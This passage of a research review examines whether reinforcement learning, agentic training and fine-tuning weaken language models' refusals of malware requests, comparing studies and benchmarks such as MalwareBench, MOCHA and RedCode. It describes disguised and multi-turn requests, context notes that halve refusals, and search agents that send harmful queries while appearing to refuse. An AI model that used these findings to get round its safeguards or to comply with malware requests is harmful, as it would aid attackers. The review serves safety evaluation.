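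The covariance is negative when safe paths tend to earn less reward than unsafe ones, and positive when they tend to earn more. Cho and colleagues present the formula as an upper limit on the size of the change, although their proof derives it as an exact equality. If safety and reward are statistically independent, the covariance is zero, and the model can improve at its task without becoming more or less safe. Cho and colleagues expect well-designed verifiable rewards to meet this condition, for instance by giving no reward outside the target tasks.

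### A malware request as an example

Suppose a model refuses a malware request with probability 0.8 and otherwise writes a script that runs. If training rewards neither reply, both weights are exp(0) = 1 and the probabilities stay the same. Now suppose an automatic check tests only whether a script runs, so a script earns a reward of 1 and a refusal earns 0.

| Reply | Probability before | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
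|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.0002 |
| Running script | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.9998 |

With β at 1, the script's weight is about 2.72 and the refusal's is 1. The average weight is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.72, or 1.344, and the new probability of refusing is 0.8 ÷ 1.344, or about 0.60. The covariance formula gives the same result, a change of −0.275 ÷ 1.344, or about −0.20. With β at 0.1, the script's weight is about 22,000, and the model refuses roughly twice in 10,000 attempts.

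The same objective can therefore leave refusals intact or destroy them, depending on what the check rewards. Ordinary coding tasks don't reward malware. A developer who trained a model on hacking exercises and rewarded working exploits would come closer to the harmful case, because those are programs the model might otherwise refuse to write.

### Prompts that training never includes

The proof chooses the best probabilities for each prompt separately, which assumes that training can change the answers to one prompt without affecting the answers to any other. For an ordinary bug fix, the result is true but uninteresting because practically every answer is harmless, so there is no safety to lose.

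Coding training contains few or no malware requests. If the model never attempts one during training, neither the reward nor the KL penalty ever applies to such requests. Cho and colleagues' no-change result would hold for them if the penalty tied the model to its old answers, but training computes the penalty only on the prompts it uses. A model can therefore stay close to its starting behaviour on a million bug fixes while changing how it responds to a request for ransomware.

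Such changes are possible because a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics alone with RLVR. Its average score on twelve other kinds of task, including planning and multilingual reasoning, rose from 33.8 to 43.8. Training on one subject could also change refusals, but the theorem does not predict the direction or size of the change.

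### How much the KL penalty holds back

When reward and safety are not independent, Cho and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee. The change in safety cannot exceed the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the trained and the starting model, another measure of how far the path probabilities have moved. In the example above with β at 1, this limit is 0.51. The actual change was 0.20, so the limit is loose, but it still rules out a complete loss of refusals. With β at 0.1 or lower, the limit is about 2, and the guarantee excludes nothing because no probability can change by more than 1.

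The β values in the paper's appendix are far smaller, at 0.0001 for the models with 7 billion parameters and 0.001 for the one with 32 billion. In the example, raising the script's probability to 1 would increase the expected reward by 0.8. It would also add 1.6 units of KL divergence, which at a β of 0.0001 subtracts 0.00016 from the score. A penalty that small would not preserve refusals on any prompt where complying earned the reward.

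The small β also limits how much the theory can explain about the experiments. The theorem describes the end point of training, where a model with such a weak penalty would give almost only the highest-rewarded answers. Cho and colleagues stopped their runs early. Their 7-billion-parameter chat model scored 91.4% before training and 90.4% afterwards on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the paper names as its training data. This model was far from the theoretical optimum, and it may have kept its refusals simply because the training barely changed it.

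### What happened to harmful answers

Cho and colleagues compared six RLVR models and two supervised fine-tuned models with the models they started from. They gave each model 1,418 prompts from five public sets, which cover hate speech, polarising topics, physical danger and general harmful questions. None of the sets consists of malware requests. A classifier marked each answer as harmful or not. On average, the share marked harmful fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.75 points after supervised fine-tuning.

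The table below breaks these averages down by training run. Each figure is the average of the published rates across all the prompt sets, weighted by set size, and these figures reproduce both averages.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (pretrained) | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0% → 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% → 51.0% |
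| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% → 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code (CodeR1) | 14.5% → 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5% → 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8% → 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, OpenThinker | 9.8% → 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, s1.1 | 9.8% → 44.1% |

The average improvement under RLVR comes entirely from the two runs that began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that gave harmful answers to most of the harmful prompts before any further training. (GRPO and REINFORCE++ are two algorithms for the same kind of reinforcement learning.) The other four models, including all three that started as chat models, became slightly more harmful, by 2.4 points on average. Those three are the relevant ones for judging whether RLVR weakens refusals, because chat models already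 refuse some harmful requests before it begins.

The rise in the 32-billion-parameter model's harmfulness rate is too large to be noise. On BeaverTails, the largest of the five sets at 1,000 prompts, the rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, each with a standard error of about one percentage point. The average score from a second automatic judge, which rates answers from 0 to 4, also rose, from 1.09 to 1.35. Cho and colleagues describe this drift as marginal. It is small compared with the effect of supervised fine-tuning on the same starting model, but their claim that RLVR maintains or improves safety does not hold for this run.

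The largest improvement is also less certain than it looks. After the REINFORCE++ run, the classifier's rate on BeaverTails fell from 62.6% to 38.0%, but the second judge's score fell only from 2.90 to 2.76. The answers may have become vaguer or less complete, which the classifier's rules do not count as harmful, without the model refusing more often. The paper is also inconsistent about which model this run started from. Its table of reasoning scores lists the run under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 39.4% would be a large increase over that model's rate.

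### The one model trained on code

CodeR1 is the only RLVR model in the comparison trained on programming problems with automatic tests. Its harmfulness rate on BeaverTails was 14.9%, against 14.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a difference well within the margin of error. The second judge rated CodeR1's answers as slightly less harmful than Qwen's (1.20 against 1.45). This is the most direct evidence that rewarding a chat model for code that passes tests can leave its general harmfulness roughly unchanged.

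*Absolute Zero* (2025), a paper on a different way of training models to reason, lists CodeR1's starting model as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a separate release from the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that Cho and colleagues used for comparison. If that listing is correct, they compared CodeR1 with a close relative of its starting model, and a difference between the two chat models could hide a real change in either direction.

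The training was also small in scale. According to *Absolute Zero*, one version of CodeR1 learned from about 2,000 problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, and the other from about 12,000 problems in all. These were short exercises, while Qwen3-Coder-Next had more than 1.6 million repository tasks available. A change too small to detect after a few thousand exercises might build up over training on that scale.

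Finally, Cho and colleagues removed all the usual chat formatting from the test prompts and added only an instruction to think step by step. Using a different template changed the harmfulness scores of their 32-billion-parameter model. The comparison is fair because the format was the same before and after training, but the percentages do not measure how often these models would give harmful answers in ordinary use.

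### Why supervised fine-tuning looks so much worse

Cho and colleagues attribute the gap between the two methods to the reward, arguing that a verifiable reward lets a model gain skill without losing safety. Their comparison cannot establish this, because the two groups of models learned from very different material. The supervised models learned to imitate long reasoning traces, while Cho and colleagues' own RLVR models trained on school and competition mathematics. One of the supervised models, s1.1-32B, is a larger version of the model in which Yong and Bach documented self-jailbreaking.

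The supervised models also improved far more than the RLVR model. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, the shared starting model solved 13.3% of the problems, the RLVR model 16.7%, s1.1 53.3% and OpenThinker 60.0%. Training that changes a model this much has more chance of disrupting its refusals, whatever the method.

Hou and colleagues show how much such a mismatch can matter, though they tested reasoning ability, not safety. In their first comparison, reinforcement learning carried over to new kinds of task better than supervised fine-tuning did. But the reinforcement-learning model had produced eight attempts at each problem, while the supervised model had seen only one correct solution. When they enlarged the supervised dataset from about 15,000 examples to about 138,000 to match the total number of attempts, the supervised model did as well as the reinforcement-learning model,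 and it did better than that model when trained on a suitable mixture of answers from two models.

An equivalent test for refusals would train one copy of a model with reinforcement learning, fine-tune a second copy on the answers the first produces during training, and give both the same harmful prompts. If the fine-tuned copy refused less often, fine-tuning itself would be the cause of the lost refusals. If both refused about equally often, the more likely cause would be the long traces from other models.

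### Malware refusals after training on self-made coding tasks

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a more worrying result for models trained with *Absolute Zero*, a method in which one model both invents short coding tasks and solves them. A Python program checks each solution, and training rewards the correct ones. The tasks are harmless, and training uses no outside data.

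Shao and colleagues tested two such coding models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on the 160 requests for malicious code in RedCode-Gen, another part of Guo and colleagues' benchmark. They also tested the Qwen2.5-Coder models from which the two were trained. GPT-4o marked a reply as a refusal if it clearly declined and contained no code. Three other tests covered harmful requests in general and were scored by the share of answers judged safe.

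| Test | 7B coder, before → after | 14B coder, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| RedCode-Gen, refusal rate | 31.3% → 0.6% | 32.5% → 5.0% |
| HarmBench, safe answers | 70.5% → 63.5% | 66.5% → 60.8% |
| HEx-PHI, safe answers | 70.0% → 59.3% | 55.3% → 45.0% |
| SALAD-Bench, safe answers | 82.1% → 72.7% | 73.4% → 67.7% |

The smaller model's refusals fell from 50 to 1, and the larger model's from 52 to 8. Both models got worse by 6 to 11 points on general harm, while refusals of malware requests fell by about 30. This suggests that coding practice weakens refusals of requests for code much more than refusals of requests for advice or text. If so, a test without malware requests, like Cho and colleagues', could miss most of the decline.

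In a separate experiment, Shao and colleagues repeated the training on two 7-billion-parameter models and measured the share of safe answers on HarmBench every 10 steps for 200 steps. The share trended downward in both models. A gradual decline during training is better evidence that the training caused the change than a single comparison of two finished models.

How far this applies to commercial coding models depends on the starting models. These appear to be pretrained coding models that had not gone through chat training, which would fit with their refusing less than a third of plain malware requests before the training. If so, the training removed only a weak, unintended tendency to refuse, and refusals that a developer trains in deliberately might last longer.

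The scoring also makes the size of the drop uncertain. The judge could give the lowest score to a refusal or a higher score to a reply containing code, however poor, but it had no score for a reply that did neither, which pretrained models sometimes produce. If the judge counted some of those replies as refusals, part of the drop came from models learning to answer with code every time.

The results for CodeR1 and the self-trained coders are compatible. CodeR1 probably began as a chat model with trained-in refusals, and its testers gave it prompts that had little to do with programming. The self-trained coders probably had no such refusals, and their testers asked for malware. Neither group ran the 160 RedCode-Gen requests on CodeR1 and its true parent, which would take very little computing power and would show which difference matters.

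### Learning to search, and what it does to refusals

Writing one function in reply to one prompt is very different from acting as an agent. The most careful before-and-after study of reinforcement learning with tools concerns web search. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained chat models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, to answer harmless factual questions by querying a search engine. Correct answers earned most of the reward, and the KL penalty had a small coefficient of 0.001.

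They then tested the models on harmful instructions, including some about cybercrime. An automatic judge gave each model a refusal score out of 100 and separately rated the safety of every search query. On plain requests, the refusal scores before and after agentic training differed by less than one point. When asked how to launder money, the trained Qwen model searched for the legal consequences of money laundering.

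With web search, the trained Llama model sent harmful queries in 57.1% of cases, even though its refusal score was about as high as before. An agent can therefore refuse in its reply and still take harmful steps, which a test of only the final reply would miss.

Yang and colleagues also created a condition in which the model ran a search before it could refuse. All the models then searched less safely, and the trained ones did worse than their starting models in both families and at all four sizes. Many of the trained models then sent several harmful queries in a row. The paper's main figure, a fall in query safety of up to 69.6%, is hard to interpret because the paper describes it in two ways. In the introduction it is the gap between trained and untrained models, but in the results section it is the gap between trained models with and without the early search. In another experiment, apparently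 under the same condition, the untrained Qwen model scored only 36.1 out of 100, so much of the weakness was there before reinforcement learning began.

Checkpoints strengthen the case for some causal effect. Over 200 training steps, the models answered more questions correctly and their queries under this condition became steadily more harmful. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between chat training and the search reward. Chat training had taught the models to turn a harmful request into a safer query, whereas the search reward favoured queries close to the user's wording, because these tend to find the answer.

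Changing the reward restored the safety of the model's search queries. Yang and colleagues identified a direction in the chat model's internal activity that separates harmful queries from safe ones, then reduced the reward whenever a query during training pointed in the harmful direction. Query safety returned to its original level, even though the training questions were all harmless, and accuracy barely fell. These runs also used a KL coefficient of 0.01, ten times as large as before, which could account for the recovery. But safety did not recover in a control run that penalised a random direction. That run probably used the larger coefficient too, in which case the recovery came from the targeted penalty rather than the stronger general penalty on moving away from the starting model.

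A coding agent could have the same weakness because it often begins by listing files or running a command, so its first action may come before any sentence in which it could refuse. In a related result, Hahm and colleagues found that agents lost their tendency to open with a refusal under supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues call the effect on code execution an open question. They trained each configuration only once, although the pattern held across sixteen configurations.

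### Agents that operate a computer, and rewards that include safety

Shao and colleagues tested one agent that operates a graphical desktop, SEAgent, which learns from its own attempts at computer tasks that get harder as it improves. After this training, the share of cases with unsafe results on RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for such agents, rose from 39.5% to 55.3% overall and from 68.2% to 77.3% in cases involving code. These figures include only completed harm, so the agent's greater skill could explain part of the rise.

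In at least some individual runs, the agent's willingness changed. Before training, it refused to doctor a picture and insert it into a video meant to frighten people, but afterwards it carried out the instruction. It also stopped avoiding phishing sites, but there the danger comes from the web page rather than the user, so this change has little bearing on whether an agent would write malware on request.

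Reinforcement learning can also make models safer when the reward covers safety. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained a DeepSeek-R1 distillation with REINFORCE++, which Cho and colleagues also used in one of their runs, but scored its answers for safety. The model refused more harmful requests and did slightly better at competition mathematics. *SafeSearch* (2025) describes a similar scheme for search agents that rewards safety and usefulness together. Both papers show that a developer can use reinforcement learning to strengthen refusals, provided that the training prompts include harmful requests, but neither tests ordinary coding training, which rewards only finished tasks.

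### No before-and-after test of agentic coding

No known study measures refusals of malware requests before and after agentic reinforcement learning on code. The closest experiments each lack part of this design. CodeR1 was trained with tested code but was not given malware requests. The self-trained coders were given such requests, but their training used short tasks without tools. The search agents had tools but did not write software.

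One result for Qwen3-Coder resembles the missing evidence, but the model's parameters never changed. Shao and colleagues ran the 480-billion-parameter version on RedCode-Gen, and it refused 99.4% of the requests. They then let it work through a set of real software bugs for three rounds and summarise the strategies that had helped. With these notes in its context, it refused only 54.4% of the same requests, and its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. They call this evolution, but the notes alone caused the drop in refusals.

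The first of those figures shows that a model can undergo very large-scale agentic reinforcement learning and still refuse almost every request in this set, though later safety training may have restored those refusals. The second shows that a few pages of harmless notes changed the refusal rate by 45 percentage points, more than RLVR did in any of the studies above. The missing experiment would therefore have to run both checkpoints with the same instructions, memory and tools.

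## Benchmarks that ask for malware in a single message

No test compares a model before and after agentic coding training, so most direct evidence on malware requests comes from finished models. In the simplest benchmarks, each request is a single chat message. These tests measure levels of compliance, though comparing related models gives some hints about causes.

Chen and colleagues released RMCBench, an early benchmark of this kind, in 2024. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026), a review of thirteen sets of malicious coding prompts, calls it the first benchmark designed to measure how well models resist requests for malicious code. RMCBench contains 473 prompts, and the 11 models in the original test refused 28.71% of them on average.

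That average combines two tasks. The models refused 40.36% of the prompts that described a program in words, but only 11.52% of those that supplied existing code to complete or translate. The average therefore depends on the mix of prompts, about 60% of which were descriptions in words, judging by the three figures. The models tested included GPT-4 but not o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, so malware refusals were already weak in models that came before the recent focus on reasoning and agentic training.

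### From a request to a refusal rate

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe a later benchmark, MalwareBench, in *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*. Experts on the team wrote 320 malware requests by hand. They sorted the requests by purpose, such as stealing information, destroying a system or knocking a service offline, and varied the operating system. The published percentages imply that 93 requests are "rough", naming only a general type of malware, and 227 are "detailed", specifying features or a target. The team also rewrote every request in 11 ways that disguise its purpose, which produced 3,520 further prompts.

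They then tested 29 models, with 350 million to 671 billion parameters, at a temperature of 0.9. This setting makes answers vary between attempts, so a second run would give slightly different rates. With 320 requests, chance alone can move a refusal rate by about five percentage points either way.

A judge model reads each answer and decides whether it is a refusal. A refusal scores 0. Any other answer gets a grade from 1 to 4:

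- 1 for an incoherent or irrelevant answer
- 2 for the basic idea without code
- 3 for detailed steps with brief, flawed code
- 4 for a full explanation with well-developed code that does what the user asked

This scheme separates refusal from failure, since a model that responds with nonsense scores 1 rather than 0. But the judge does not run the code, so a grade of 4 means only that the program looks complete.

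Li and colleagues compared the output of three judge models with the majority label from three experts, who labelled 300 answers by hand. On whether an answer was a refusal, GPT-4o agreed with the experts 89.67% of the time, Llama-3.3-70B 87% and GPT-4o-mini 74%. Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's errors went in one direction, and it probably mistook other answers for refusals. On the disguised requests, it reported an average refusal rate of 63.20%, while GPT-4o reported 45.05% and Llama 40.68%.

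The choice of judge can therefore matter as much as the choice of model. DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate on the disguised requests was 25% with GPT-4o as the judge and 50% with GPT-4o-mini. The main results for disguised requests average all three judges, so the reported refusal rates are too high if GPT-4o-mini is wrong. The results for plain requests seem to come from a single judge or a majority vote, since every published rate corresponds to a whole number of requests out of 320.

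### Plain and disguised requests

According to the abstract, models refused an average of 60.93% of plain malware requests and 39.92% of disguised ones. But Li and colleagues give plain-request rates for only 12 of the 29 models. The table below shows those 12 models' refusal rates for both kinds of request. The last column gives the average grade of the answers that were not refusals, calculated from the published scores.

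| Model | Refusal rate, plain | Refusal rate, disguised | Average grade of other answers, plain (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-70B (coding) | 89.69% | 76.86% | 3.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.25% | 61.25% | 3.7 |
| Qwen-Coder-Turbo (coding) | 73.44% | 58.81% | 4.0 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 70.31% | 77.29% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (coding) | 69.69% | 53.64% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o, "nosafe" version | 68.44% | 54.19% | 4.0 |
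| CodeGen-Multi, 350 million (coding) | 65.63% | 54.57% | 1.5 |
| CodeLlama-7B (coding) | 54.38% | 48.37% | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 54.38% | 33.54% | 3.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.75% | 53.45% | 4.0 |
| Mistral Large | 32.19% | 29.82% | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25.31% | 39.96% | 4.0 |

The refusal rates for plain requests average 61.12%, close to the abstract's figure. The rates for disguised requests average 53.48% for these 12 models and 49.65% for all 29, well above the abstract's 39.92%. For models tested both ways, disguising the requests therefore lowered refusals by about 8 points, or by about 12 if GPT-4o is the only judge for the disguised requests, rather than by the 21 points that the abstract implies. Two models, o1-preview and Llama-3.3-70B, refused disguised requests more often than plain ones, even with GPT-4o as the only judge, so some of the disguises may have made the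 models more likely to refuse.

When the models did not refuse a plain request, they nearly always wrote a program that the judge considered complete. These answers averaged at least 3.6 out of 4 for every model except CodeGen-Multi. For the other models, the outcome depended mostly on whether the model refused, and more programming skill would have changed little. This makes MalwareBench's plain requests a fairly clean measure of refusal, at least for programs short enough to fit in one chat answer.

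CodeGen-Multi, a tiny model, mostly produced irrelevant text, so its 66% refusal rate is hard to believe. On disguised requests, the three judges put its refusal rate at 43%, 81% and 40%. A judge can easily mistake rambling or empty output for a refusal, which may also have affected Shao and colleagues' refusal rates for coding models before self-training.

### Coding models, reasoning models and their siblings

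MalwareBench provides no evidence that coding models refuse less often than general ones. Li and colleagues report that coding models refused 70.56% of plain requests and general models 51.19%. The general-model average excludes o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and including them raises it to 54.4%. The comparison covers only five coding models, but removing one of them, CodeGen-Multi, slightly raises the coding average.

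All 29 models received the disguised requests, which allows a broader comparison. The 15 coding models averaged 48.7% on them and the 14 general models 50.6%, practically the same. The ranges also overlap almost completely, from 20.5% (WizardCoder) to 76.9% (CodeLlama-70B) for coding models and from 29.8% (Mistral Large) to 77.3% (o1) for general models.

Comparing models from the same developer is more informative than comparing these averages, because those models are more likely to share a safety policy. Qwen-Coder-Turbo is the only Qwen model with a published refusal rate for plain requests, so comparing it with Qwen's general models also requires using disguised requests. It refused 58.8% of them, compared with 44.8% for Qwen-Turbo, 48.6% for Qwen-Plus and 63.2% for Qwen-Max. The open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder models refused less, at 49.7% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 38.4% for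 the 32-billion-parameter version. DeepSeek's coding model refused 53.6%, and its general chat model of the same size refused 43.4%. The coding model therefore refused more often in the two closest pairs, which are Qwen-Coder-Turbo with Qwen-Turbo and the two DeepSeek models.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, before Qwen3-Coder and its large-scale agentic training. The results show that a developer can specialise a model in code without making it unusually willing to write malware. They do not show whether the same is true of reinforcement learning across hundreds of thousands of repository tasks.

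Results for the two reasoning models conflict. DeepSeek-R1 refused 54.38% of plain requests, 15 percentage points less than DeepSeek-Coder-V2, and on disguised requests it refused about 10 points less than DeepSeek's general chat model. But R1 is much larger and newer than those models, and DeepSeek may have trained it on different safety data. OpenAI's o1-preview refused 225 of the 320 plain requests and the "nosafe" version of GPT-4o refused 219, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On disguised requests, o1-preview refused 77.3% and the ordinary GPT-4o refused 65.5%.

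Reasoning models as a group therefore do not refuse less often than other models. The pattern fits the hypothesis that reasoning helps refusal only in models whose safety training included reasoning about harmful requests, but the support is weak because MalwareBench tested only two reasoning models and did not test either one before and after its reasoning training. Li and colleagues conclude, more modestly, that reasoning models give high-quality answers to malicious requests when their safety training is weak.

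### Size and developer

Neither a model's size nor its developer explains much about its refusal rate. CodeLlama-70B refused 35 percentage points more of the plain requests than CodeLlama-7B, but Llama-3.3-70B refused 28 points fewer than Llama-3-8B. All four models come from Meta. The two 70-billion-parameter models are at opposite ends of the table, with CodeLlama-70B, a coding model, refusing 64 points more than Llama-3.3-70B.

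Training choices for individual models are a more likely explanation. Li and colleagues looked for one in Meta's technical reports. CodeLlama reused Llama 2's instruction data, which included a large amount of safety material. Meta released Llama 3 together with Llama Guard, a separate program that checks a model's inputs and outputs, and Li and colleagues suggest that the company's engineers may have worried less about refusals in the model itself. Meta documented the data reuse, but the engineers' motives are a guess. The data cannot be the whole explanation, because CodeLlama-7B belongs to the same series and refused far less than the larger CodeLlama model.

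MalwareBench contains no legitimate security requests, so its results cannot show whether CodeLlama-70B recognised malware requests well or refused anything that sounded like hacking. Few of the thirteen prompt sets in Young and Moody's review test for this difference. The second version of CyberSecEval, a benchmark series from Meta, includes a "false refusal rate" for harmless requests that resemble malicious ones, and JailbreakBench pairs its 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless counterparts.

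### MOCHA

Wahed and colleagues tested another twenty models with MOCHA, a benchmark they released in 2025. They used language models to expand 387 short descriptions into 1,821 single-message requests for 13 types of malware, such as worms, ransomware and keyloggers. They also wrote disguised versions and conversations that spread a request over several messages. Young and Moody summarise the results.

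Average refusal rates ranged from 13.0% to 54.5% for the closed models and from 2.5% to 49.0% for the open-weight models. These averages seem to mix the different kinds of prompt, so they understate how often the models refused a direct request. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's refusal rate was 54.1 percentage points lower in the conversations than on single messages, so it must have refused at least 54.1% of the single messages, which is higher than the best average for any open-weight model.

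This 14-billion-parameter Qwen coder, from the generation before Qwen3-Coder, refused at least 54% of requests, a rate similar to many of MalwareBench's results for plain requests. It therefore had a real tendency to refuse, which later training could have strengthened or weakened.

Wahed and colleagues also fine-tuned models on MOCHA's 10,084 training examples. They reported refusal rates up to 36% higher on MOCHA and up to 32.4% higher on other benchmarks, with no loss on two standard programming tests. This agrees with Yong and Bach's finding that a few safety examples restored most of a reasoning model's refusals.

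### Requests for code and requests for knowledge

Young and Moody divided harmful prompts into requests for code and requests for knowledge using the votes of five language models, each from a different company. All five models received the same short instruction and eight worked examples, four for each label. They labelled the 6,675 prompts in the collection without answering them.

A label needed votes from three of the five judges. All five agreed on 76.9% of the prompts, and at least four agreed on 95.0%. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.767. Four prompts had no majority label. Each asked for something like a video game that promotes violence, which could mean either finished software or a design idea.

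An earlier version of the collection provides a check on these labels. Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, labelled 3,133 of the same prompts with a mostly different panel of judges, and the two panels gave the same label to 94.45% of them. Qwen3-Coder-Next was on both panels, contrary to the later paper's claim that they had no judge in common. One shared judge with one vote in five could not produce this much agreement by itself, so the distinction looks stable. However, no human labelled a sample of the prompts, and the language models on both panels could have misread them in the same way.

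The labels also contradict part of the argument for making them. Young and Moody's earlier paper criticised existing benchmarks, including RMCBench and MalwareBench, for mixing requests for code with requests for knowledge, but the judges labelled every prompt in those two benchmarks as a request for code. Other benchmarks do mix the two. In AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests from 2023, only 123 of 520 prompts ask for code, so a coding model's refusal rate on it mostly measures how the model handles requests for text. Young and Moody also used 1,820 cyberattack prompts from CySecBench, of which 702 ask for code.

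Separating requests to explain malware from requests to write it also helps in judging whether a refusal is desirable. Defenders, teachers and students need to discuss how attacks work, and Young and Moody warn that models which refuse all such questions could hold back education and research. A model that explains how keyloggers work but declines to write one may be behaving sensibly, yet it would get a mediocre score on a benchmark that mixes the two kinds of request.

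### A test of thirteen coding models

Young and Moody also tested thirteen coding models on both kinds of request. They had not published this test when they wrote their May 2026 review, which summarizes it only briefly. The models refused nearly all the knowledge requests but fewer of the code requests, and the gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models.

If the result holds up, it is the most direct evidence that coding models are least cautious about malware requests, where their caution matters most. It also agrees with Shao and colleagues' experiment, in which training on self-made coding tasks weakened refusals of malware requests much more than caution about other kinds of harm.

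The size of the gap is uncertain because the two sets of requests probably differ in more than the kind of answer they ask for. The first version of the prompt collection was meant for this kind of test, but all 388 of its knowledge requests come from AdvBench. Many AdvBench prompts have nothing to do with computers. The worked examples for the judges, which resemble AdvBench's prompts, include a plan for a terrorist attack and instructions for insider trading. Chat models refused AdvBench's plain requests almost every time in 2023, and developers have had years to train against such a well-known list. The code requests come from all four of that version's sources, and many of them are less familiar.

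Part of the gap may therefore reflect how blatant or well known the requests are. A fairer test would compare AdvBench's requests for code with its requests for knowledge, or ask each model both to explain a particular piece of malware and to write it. If the gap remained in either test, that would be good evidence that the models refuse less often when asked for code. To attribute the gap to coding training, researchers would also have to test general models from the same developers, since those might show the same gap.

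### Why rates from different benchmarks cannot be compared

Chat models refused nearly all of AdvBench's plain requests, but a year later RMCBench found an average refusal rate below 30%. The two benchmarks tested different models, and their requests also differed greatly. Young and Moody found such differences throughout their thirteen prompt sets, which range from 100 to 12,662 prompts. Some sets consist of plain requests, others consist of disguised ones, and two, RedCode and JAWS-Bench, test models acting as agents. They chose not to calculate an overall refusal rate because it would have no clear meaning.

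Refusal rates on MalwareBench depend heavily on the mixture of rough and detailed requests. Among plain requests, o1-preview refused 44.09% of the rough ones and 81.06% of the detailed ones, while DeepSeek-R1 refused 32.26% and 63.44%, respectively. o1-preview could therefore refuse about half as often on a benchmark of mostly rough requests as on one of mostly detailed requests.

The type of malware has a similar effect. The 29 models refused an average of 71.4% of disguised requests for denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website or server, but only 37.8% of disguised requests for malware that steals information. The method of averaging also changes the result. DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate on disguised requests is 33.5% if every prompt counts equally and 39.2% if every category does. Li and colleagues publish both figures, in different tables.

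Judges add further uncertainty. According to Young and Moody, none of the thirteen sets comes with a standard statistic for how well independent raters agree on whether an answer is a refusal. Li and colleagues' 300 expert-labelled answers do provide a small human baseline for checking the judge, and JailbreakBench also has 300 human judgements, so Young and Moody are wrong to write that no set has such a baseline.

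The review supports its warning with a study by Movva and colleagues, in which GPT-4's safety ratings of conversations had a correlation of only 0.59 with human ratings. Young and Moody's earlier paper reports that the median human rater in the same study reached 0.51. Because people also disagree about safety, a low correlation does not prove that the judge is worse than a person. Refusals should be easier to recognise than degrees of safety, but GPT-4o-mini's error rate as a judge on MalwareBench was still 26%.

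The company that hosts a model can also distort the results by filtering prompts before the model receives them. When Young and Moody labelled their prompts, one hosting service repeatedly blocked 123 of the 6,675 messages meant for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Harmless messages got through during the same period. Of the blocked prompts, 115 came from AdvBench, or 22% of that benchmark's prompts. Young and Moody recorded the blocks as errors. A researcher who ran a refusal test through the same service and counted them as refusals could overstate the model's refusal rate on AdvBench by up to 22 percentage points.

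An outside content filter may also have affected MalwareBench's results. The ordinary GPT-4o refused 65.5% of disguised requests, and the "nosafe" version refused 54.2%. For one type of disguise, the rates were 99.4% and 43.5%. The name suggests that the "nosafe" version ran without such a filter. If so, the filter accounted for about 11 points of GPT-4o's overall refusal rate on disguised requests.

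A refusal rate measured through a filtered service may overstate how often an open-weight model would refuse on a criminal's own computer, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter. This matters less for a closed model, since most users can reach it only through a service with the same kind of filter.

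## Benchmarks in which the model acts as a coding agent

A chat benchmark gives a model one message and one chance to refuse. When the model acts as a coding agent, it receives the request along with standing instructions, a folder of files and a set of tools, and it can take dozens of steps before it finishes. It may refuse at first and comply later, or start work and stop once the program's purpose becomes clear. Steps that look ordinary one by one can also be harmful in combination. For example, a backup program and a program that steals data both read a folder, compress its contents and send them to a server.

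The harness also lets researchers run the resulting code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, whereas MalwareBench's judges only read the code.

A low refusal rate in a harness has at least three possible causes. The request's harmful purpose may be hard to see, the harness's instructions and tools may push the model towards acting, or training may have made the model less likely to refuse. To isolate one cause, an experiment has to vary it while keeping the other two fixed.

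### RedCode

Guo and colleagues built RedCode in 2024 and believe it was the first detailed safety test of coding agents on real systems. Its larger part, RedCode-Exec, contains 4,050 prompts to carry out risky operations in 25 scenarios. Twelve scenarios come from earlier safety benchmarks and 13 from a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The team wrote each operation as code, then described it in plain English at two levels of detail.

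RedCode-Exec tested 19 agents, each pairing a model with one of three harnesses (OpenCodeInterpreter, CodeAct or ReAct). There were 17 different models, because two CodeLlama models ran in two harnesses each. The agents refused most often when an operation threatened the operating system or its files, and seldom when the code merely contained a security bug. The refusal rate on RedCode-Exec therefore depends heavily on the mix of scenarios.

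The smaller part, RedCode-Gen, contains 160 malware requests, 20 from each of eight groups that include ransomware, rootkits and adware. Guo and colleagues gave these to nine models. GPT-4 scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 5 for complete code. The team also used VirusTotal, which scans files with many commercial antivirus products, to see whether any of them detected the program as malware.

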